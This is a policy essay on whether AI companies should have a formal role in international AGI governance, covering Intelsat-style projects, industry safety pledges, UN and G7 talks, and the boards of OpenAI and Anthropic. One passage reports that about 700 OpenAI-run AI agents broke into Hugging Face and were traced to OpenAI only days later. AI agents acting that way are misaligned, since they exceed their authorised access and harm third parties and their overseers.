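Several writers have proposed international arrangements for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill and Hadshar suggest early Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project led by the United States and its allies. They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They do not claim that such a project is desirable, only that Intelsat shows how one could work.

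Under the proposal for an AI project modelled on Intelsat, existing companies would mainly be contractors. COMSAT hired other firms to develop the satellites, and members' firms received contracts in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Supermajority voting would give allies a real say while leaving the United States in control. The project could start with a few countries on interim terms. Intelsat took two years to set up after the 1962 Act and reached global coverage five years later.

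The comparison is weakest on the role of companies. In the early 1960s, the US government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets. Forethought acknowledges that AGI development is commercial and that private owners hold almost all the specialised chips. It replies that governments may become more involved as costs, military importance and safety risks grow, though it is unsure when. AGI's military value would also make the United States less willing to share it, so Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few close allies.

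The United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. Forethought thinks this makes a deal more attractive to both sides but could slow the talks. A frontier company could also slow them, because American negotiators would be offering access to models that the company owns. In 1964, they could offer access to a satellite system that the government had the power to launch.

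### Companies as investors without votes

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turns the Intelsat model into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training models above 10²⁷ operations outside the project without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft because MacAskill's project is meant to build superintelligence.

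The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models. Choosing the contractor would be a major decision, and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Companies could also buy non-voting shares, which MacAskill hopes would raise money and make the plan more acceptable to business.

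| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members | 15% in total | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not specified |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

Even without votes, the companies' shares could change the balance between the states. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of at most 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. If the project counted the shares as uncast votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points. Unless the countries in good standing could vote, it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 points, and a founder with even half a point could block a decision. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members,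 but his draft treaty omits this safeguard. A treaty on these lines would have to settle how to count the companies' shares and whether to include the safeguard.

The companies would lose a vote, and any developer that did not win the contract would also have to stop its most advanced work. The winner would no longer own what it built. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that contract work would appeal to firms that could run complete AGI programmes of their own. But MacAskill thinks the larger training budget would make companies want to work on the project. The ban on outside training would also make refusing less attractive, if the governments could enforce it.

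MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong. To limit American control, he proposes placing half the data centres outside the United States, giving the leaders of every founding country a switch that could shut the data centres down, and dividing the encrypted model weights among those countries. These measures are aimed at governments, but would also make it harder for a contractor to take the models and leave.

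### Leaving development with the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies and let investors around the world buy into them. States would buy shares in a company rather than admit companies to an organisation of states. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could hold shares up to a limit such as 20 per cent for any one country. Some classes of share would carry more votes, and a company could reserve those for citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI.

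The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from developing or releasing a dangerous model. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom would back this promise with laws, treaties and data centres in several countries, which could seize the data centres if the United States broke it. He sees an advantage in requiring both the company and the government to approve a dangerous step, since a state-run project needs only the government's approval.

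His argument is largely about speed and property rights. Companies and investors already exist, while a new international organisation could take years to create. He argues that American courts protect property better than they protect treaties. In 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to share atomic research, but Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas it cannot override the constitutional right to compensation for seized property, which also protects foreigners.

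Bostrom answers the charge that shareholding favours the rich by comparing it with nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they owned equal parts of a national project and foreigners owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. However, an international project that gave every country an equal stake would have a lower coefficient than either.

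The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for work that he believed had increased the risk of human extinction. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion. Bostrom replied that society should be wary of confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, though governments could tax enormous gains more heavily. Rates approaching 100 per cent would be incompatible with his model.

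The model also does little to stop other countries from building their own AGI. Bostrom concedes that a chance to buy shares would not currently make America's rivals give up their programmes, though he says it might reduce their urgency or scale. He adds that states could still make arms control agreements alongside the model, in which case the question of how to bind the companies would return.

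Anthropic's stock market listing brought one frontier company closer to Bostrom's model, but owning shares guarantees little. Under an order like the export order of June 2026, a foreign shareholder would still own the shares and might profit from them, but could not use the company's AI models.

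## Pledges and consultation without a vote

Companies have had much less say in diplomacy over cyberspace and AI than COMSAT had in Intelsat. Governments have consulted them and welcomed their pledges, but have kept the decisions for themselves. Consultations and pledges can happen quickly, but checking whether a company has kept its pledge is harder.

### Microsoft's campaign for rules in cyberspace

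In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that the world needed a "Digital Geneva Convention". The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect civilians in wartime, and Smith wanted governments to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure such as power grids, and to report software flaws to the maker instead of saving them for later use. An independent body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

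Only governments could make such a treaty, and none proposed negotiating Smith's version. The states with the strongest hacking units had obvious reasons not to want an investigator.

Smith also said that, without waiting for a treaty, the technology industry should become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that protected customers everywhere and helped nobody attack them. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord along these lines, promising not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the original signatories. More than a hundred other companies joined later.

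Signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord report on their joint work, but nobody checks whether any of them has secretly helped an intelligence agency. A company that did so would risk bad publicity and perhaps removal from the list of signatories. The accord also covers only cyberattacks. Seven months after signing it, Microsoft won a US Army contract worth up to $480 million for headsets intended to make soldiers more lethal. The contract did not breach the accord, but few people would expect a neutral "digital Switzerland" to accept it.

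In November 2018, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a statement of nine principles. About fifty states and more than two hundred companies initially endorsed the same text. The United States did not join until 2021, and Russia and China stayed out. Governments could accept companies as equals because the Paris Call was not binding. It required no reports and assigned no one to hear complaints.

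### Who may attend the UN's cyber talks

States negotiate rules of conduct in cyberspace mainly at the United Nations. From 2019, they did so in an open-ended working group, which every member state could join. Non-profit organisations with consultative status at the UN could attend its formal sessions. Companies and everyone else had to apply, and a single state could keep an applicant out without giving a reason. Eighteen organisations without consultative status applied to attend in 2019, and none got in.

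A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. After months of argument about attendance, its members agreed in April 2022 that a state objecting to an organisation's attendance would inform the chair and could choose to explain why. Russia then reportedly blocked 27 organisations and Ukraine blocked five. The chair held informal meetings for the excluded organisations, so a barred company could still talk to delegates, but not in the sessions where they discussed the text.

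In July 2025 the group's members agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, and kept the rule that any state can veto the attendance of an organisation without consultative status. Organisations that are admitted may submit papers and speak at set times, but only states negotiate and take decisions, which they do by consensus. If a UN meeting on training limits used the same rules, China could exclude Anthropic and the United States could exclude DeepSeek.

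Companies that take part in negotiations may still have little effect on the outcome. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord sent representatives to the negotiations on a UN convention against cybercrime. They warned that the draft would endanger security researchers and help governments secretly obtain personal data, and eventually urged states to reject it. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and more than sixty states signed it the following October.

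### Neutrality in the war in Ukraine

Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks. It alerted the Ukrainian government and, by its own account, updated its antivirus program within three hours to recognise the software. It then helped Ukrainian ministries move their data to servers abroad. In March, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, saying it was working closely with the American, British and European authorities on sanctions. By November, it valued its support for Ukraine at more than $400 million.

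On a literal reading, Microsoft kept its promise. It helped a customer defend itself, and there is no public evidence that it helped anyone attack. But it clearly took a side. Its home state was arming Ukraine and imposing sanctions on Russia, and Microsoft could not have gone on selling to both countries as a neutral supplier.

SpaceX had made no comparable pledge. Its Starlink satellites began serving Ukraine within hours of a minister's public appeal to its owner, Elon Musk, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them for communications and drones. Musk decided the limits of that help, and in September 2022 he refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, saying that doing so would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

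Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over part of the front in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in June 2023, so at least some of the service no longer depended on Musk's goodwill.

Russia did not treat the companies as neutral. In October 2022, one of its diplomats told a UN committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

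An American AI company that promised neutrality would also come into conflict with its own government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. If Anthropic promised Brazil that the United States would never use Claude against Brazilian networks, it could lose its federal business for keeping that promise.

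### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the industry's main pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level.

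The companies set their own limits and choose their own tests. They promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", but the two host governments gained no power to inspect the companies or penalise them. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have therefore had to check whether the companies keep their promises.

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, which left eight signatories without a framework on METR's list, including IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version and released it in August 2025.

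Google has faced the most public accusation of a breach. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later, and that report was short. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute went no further because no one had the authority to settle it.

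Some companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

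Both changes are hard to reconcile with the promise to hold back a dangerous model, although the companies could reply that the Seoul text lets them revise their own frameworks. They also fit the bargaining problem described earlier, because with twenty separate pledges no company can be sure that its rivals are bound too.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies' compliance with an earlier set of pledges, made to the Biden administration in 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent. A company that kept its promises without publishing the evidence would score badly, so the results may understate compliance. Governments relying on a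 pledge would have the same difficulty, since they too would see only what the company published.

Legislation can turn such a pledge into a duty. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still write the frameworks, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

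### Chinese companies' pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a similar set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by deliberately attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do.

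These promises overlap with those made in Seoul, but they did not require a company to define an intolerable level of risk or to hold back a model that exceeded it. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge but not the Seoul one, so it has never promised other countries that it would withhold a dangerous model.

The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Tanner and colleagues write that the academy launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026 inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. Foreign testers who joined might learn more about how Chinese models perform, but they would still need permission to examine a model before release.

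### States as gatekeepers

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that states still control the process of governing AI, although company pledges can give the impression that firms now govern alongside them. He studied public documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7, and attended several meetings until mid-2025. He also cites anonymous interviews with a government representative at the OECD and a diplomat.

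Natorski followed international commitments from agenda-setting through negotiation to implementation, and found governments in charge at each stage. About 2,000 people, including some from industry and universities, attended the first summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint statement before they arrived. Experts and companies at first contributed to the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but the United States asked that the most sensitive negotiations be held without observers.

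Governments also kept their commitments separate from those of companies. The G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, has a "Friends Group" for states and a partners' community whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the Seoul summit, leaders and ministers issued their own declarations alongside the companies' pledges. Natorski concludes that non-state actors usually take part at the consultation stage and cannot bypass the "gate-keeping roles" of governments.

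The study is convincing about who held formal authority, but it provides less evidence about who influenced the officials. At the OECD, for example, the chairman steered the discussion toward a text on AI that the United States would accept. If American companies had already shaped Washington's position, the documents and meetings Natorski studied might not have shown it. He acknowledges that industry may influence states indirectly and leaves the question to later research. His evidence also ends a year before AI executives met the leaders of the G7.

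### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met AI executives over a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that about a dozen executives attended. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere, and start-ups from India and Japan.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models and provide impartial analysis of their risks. Much of this account comes from unnamed people who spoke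 to CNBC, and Altman's proposal comes from an OpenAI briefing.

Brookings quotes Hassabis as wanting "a U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies. Such a body would help the companies, because one set of rules would let them sell the same product in many countries. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". A body that excluded China could not police a settlement that included it, though it could serve an alliance.

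The force of an international AI body's standards would depend on what happened to those who ignored them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and may blacklist countries that ignore them. Brookings, which discloses Google and Meta among its donors, cites the task force as a precedent. In AI, an equivalent penalty might be withholding advanced chips from a country whose regulator let companies ignore the required tests.

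The lunch produced no binding commitments. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the G7's digital ministers had updated the process's system for company reports only weeks earlier.

Attending the lunch did not protect the executives from their own governments either. Amodei asked the United States to lead the world on AI five days after the export order that shut down Anthropic's two newest models, while the company was still negotiating to have the order lifted.

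### Geneva in July

On 6 and 7 July, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, universities and civil society groups. Officials had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments gave top priority to building up countries' AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first.

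The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave governments a way to hear companies' views, but it did not bind the companies to anything. In a later discussion organised by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, some participants welcomed the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

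Another body launched that month, the AI for Good Global Commission, gives executives a more equal place. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. But its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and governments and technology companies have little reason to disagree about that. Its membership would be much more controversial if it could limit the size of the models Anthropic trains.

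China has favoured cooperation between governments. Natorski notes that the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023, treats countries as the only actors in international cooperation on AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

### Companies and staff ask states to act

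In a July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies asked for government action. Staff can draw attention to a danger, but they cannot commit their employers to anything. On 9 September, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

Three days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

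Embedded evaluators would address a weakness of the Seoul commitments, because someone other than the company could see whether it was keeping its promises. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. A foreign government would want to know who paid the evaluators and whether they could report a problem without the company's permission.

Coordinating the pace of development would be harder. The companies would need protection from antitrust law, as the oil companies did in 1971. They would also need governments to restrain foreign rivals and any developer that refused to join. Amodei was not asking the United States to give up its lead. The essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing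 could reasonably suspect that the slowdown he had in mind would keep China second.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. Clark had addressed the Council for Anthropic in July 2023. Rule 39 of the Council's procedure lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. Those invited may speak, but only the Council's fifteen members take part in the decision. The United States can veto any binding resolution, and Trump has since said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

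### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee.

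An external auditor would improve on Seoul, where the companies mostly reported on themselves. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

If a company broke the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish it under American law for deceiving consumers with misleading public statements. China could not act on the breach, because the companies made no promises to it. The accord might still help a settlement indirectly. If the auditors did their work well and the US government saw the results, it would know more about its own companies before it made promises on their behalf.

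Government testing could provide a further check. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The executive order of June 2026 created a separate process for giving officials early access. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this process will be connected to the voluntary evaluations, and that the order gives no purpose for the early access beyond deciding which models it covers.

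### The US–China dialogue

The public record shows no company taking part in the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The first meeting was in New York on 20 September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists the participants as Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* says He and Bessent created the dialogue. China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

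These accounts do not rule out that American officials privately consulted OpenAI before the meeting, or that Chinese officials consulted DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts unofficially in Geneva the previous year. But no executive appears to have had a recognised role in the dialogue between the governments.

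The conduct of companies has been central to the dispute between the two countries. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American side kept export controls on chips out of the September talks. These controls limit what Chinese developers can build more directly than any other policy.

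Companies' absence matters most for the channel the two governments have agreed to use for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end". A summary labelled AI-generated in the newspaper's earlier article on the proposal lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses.

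An attack that summer shows what could go wrong. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

So for a week after the attack, nobody in Washington could have told Beijing whose agents had done it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials might have spent that week suspecting an American cyberattack. Even California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A hotline between governments would need a federal duty to report, with a much shorter deadline.

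The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not bring companies any closer to the dialogue. The presidents met for an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and business leaders had a separate conference. The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But no written statement included the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, as VOA reported. A company that wanted to support the understanding, perhaps by refusing to supply weapons that violated it, would have no text to follow.

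Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Earlier that year, Musk, Altman and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, were due to speak at a G20 technology meeting, according to Mullick's *Musk, Altman, Huang to speak at G20 tech meeting* (2026). But a White House official said that only the leaders of sovereign nations had been invited to the Miami summit, The National reported in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Even the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who had regularly attended in recent years, were left out.

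## Whom a company would speak for

Guest lists like the one for the Miami summit are based on the assumption that a government speaks for the people it governs. The government does not have to be democratic, since Beijing has the same legal standing to speak for China as Ottawa has to speak for Canada, but it has to answer to other states for what it does. A company has owners, staff and customers, but no population. It needs no mandate to promise that it will obey a rule, but a role in making rules for everyone else is harder to justify without one.

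### The case for a place at the table

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued that technology companies should be "parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI". Suleyman ran an AI developer, Inflection AI, at the time, so he had an interest in the answer. They accept that companies have no democratic mandate, but argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so any arrangement that leaves the companies out will fail. Under their proposal, states would still decide some matters alone and keep a final veto, and scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part.

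The claim about control now looks too strong, at least for the United States, after Anthropic switched off its best models within hours of a government order. The claim about understanding has held up better, and Segal shares it. But the developers' knowledge has gaps. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Much of what the developers know is also held by individual engineers, whom governments can hire or question. Negotiators need to be able to ask engineers whether inspectors can measure a training run, but they can do that without giving the engineers a vote.

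Bremmer and Suleyman also expect companies to follow rules more readily if they helped to write them. They argue that in earlier waves of technology regulation, governments gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly. Early involvement could prevent some mistakes, since a developer could tell negotiators, for example, whether 24 hours is long enough to trace an attack to a particular group of agents. But developers will tend to favour rules they already meet. If a treaty required safety tests costing $50 million for each new model, OpenAI could easily pay, while a start-up might have to give up.

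Companies can also influence which problems governments discuss. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* describes complaints at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where the official schedule used the industry's term "frontier AI". Eleven attending organisations signed a letter saying that the summit had concentrated on possible future dangers and neglected existing ones, such as discrimination and lost jobs. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University warned that companies might capture the process. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some of those future dangers deserved the attention, but the critics had a point about who chose the agenda.

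Another argument for a seat is that companies will have influence anyway, and it would be better in the open. On 24 September, the day after Altman addressed the UN Security Council, he joined Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos at a White House dinner with Trump and Xi, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Guests at such dinners take on no obligations, and nobody publishes minutes. A seat would put a company's requests and promises on record, but it would not end private lobbying. Employers vote at the International Labour Organization and still lobby their own governments. States could require companies to disclose their contacts with officials whether or not the companies had a seat.

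A company might also act as a check on governments. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to argue that several governments should control a project to build AGI. Suppose any one democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to use the project to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that they would all want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. On the same reasoning, requiring a company's agreement as well would reduce the chance further.

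A company's vote would protect others only if the company made its choices independently of the governments, and an American company would not be independent of Washington. Bremmer himself later worried more about companies and governments combining. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, he introduced an essay on the "frightening fusion" of corporate and government power.

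### What the objections amount to

AI company executives have made some of the clearest statements against company rule. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them. That wording would still allow developers a large part in those decisions. Amodei, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, called the risks "bigger than any one company" and asked for common testing standards. Neither statement settles whether a company should have a seat, and executives who want governments to trust them have reason to sound modest.

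The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He said the race was the result of choices the companies had made and "not a law of nature." He wanted governments to write binding rules rather than defer to the companies' self-regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, also said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies.

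Their remarks point to the risk that governments will shed responsibility. If a limit on AI failed, ministers could say that industry had agreed to it, and executives could say that ministers had approved it. The purely technical standards that Brookings distrusts would also give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". But governments can already avoid responsibility without giving companies a seat, by relying on voluntary pledges. A treaty could prevent this by keeping home states liable for their companies' failures, as the Intelsat treaty did.

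A permanent seat could also outlast the reasons for granting it. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged that smaller developers might overtake the leaders. In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven leading developers that made safety pledges to the White House. Eight months later, Suleyman and most of its staff left for Microsoft. If states had given those seven companies permanent seats in 2023, one seat would soon have belonged to a company that had left the frontier. A rival might also buy a struggling company partly to obtain its seat.

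Giving companies votes could also increase the influence of the strongest states. A council of ten countries, including the United States and China, might give each country one vote. If it also gave one to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, seven of its 16 votes would be American. China would probably ask for six company votes too. The other eight countries would then hold eight of 22 votes, or 36 per cent, down from 80 per cent before any company joined.

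The American companies would not always vote together or with their government. Anthropic has sued the Pentagon, and Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. The companies agree more about who should lead. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Altman was also among the executives who asked for a US-led coalition at Évian. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to treat their votes on that question as American votes.

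### Who controls the companies

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. They consider an extreme case in which AI improves so fast that the first organisation to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. If that organisation were a company, its systems would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. The chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if that didn't happen, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society.

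The article is a work in progress and does not claim that a government project would be better overall. In a footnote, it accepts that governments face fewer checks than companies do. A reader commented below it that elected governments have never been tested with the chance to seize so much power so quickly. A company with one vote among many would be far less dangerous than the company in the article's scenario, but other states would still want to know who controlled its vote.

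OpenAI would speak for the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and its own eight directors include Altman. It has this power through a special class of shares and will keep control as long as it holds them, under an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). It can also halt the release of a model.

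Delaware added a condition that the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that both boards had nearly the same members, who largely deferred to Altman.

The Foundation has a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of OpenAI's share price. But the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, so it is unclear whether accepting a treaty limit on training would count as one. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition that campaigns for closer scrutiny of OpenAI, also report that California's attorney general has an open investigation into the company.

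Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that almost all of the Foundation's wealth at the end of 2025 consisted of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. A settlement that limited OpenAI's business could therefore cost the charity billions of dollars that it plans to spend on causes such as disease research. This gives its directors a conflict of interest, though they might sincerely believe that a looser limit was better for humanity. Bracy and Aguilar add that the Foundation could sell its entire stake, which would remove the conflict, and still control the board.

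The board also failed a test of its independence in 2023, when it took Altman back within days of dismissing him. It had no duty to increase profits, but TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft and other investors joined the staff in pressing for his return, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. OpenAI has since reorganised, and agreements with two states now set out the Foundation's powers. Nobody yet knows whether a future board would use those powers to resist similar pressure.

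Anthropic gives partial control of the company to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in it. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold a single share that lets them choose directors but carries no right to profits. They cannot sell it or use it to dismiss Amodei directly.

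Anthropic's stock market filing states that the trust's directors will form a majority of the board, but the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders elect three more, and the company's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders expect to control. The law professor Stavros Gadinis says that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The founders own only about 10 per cent of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

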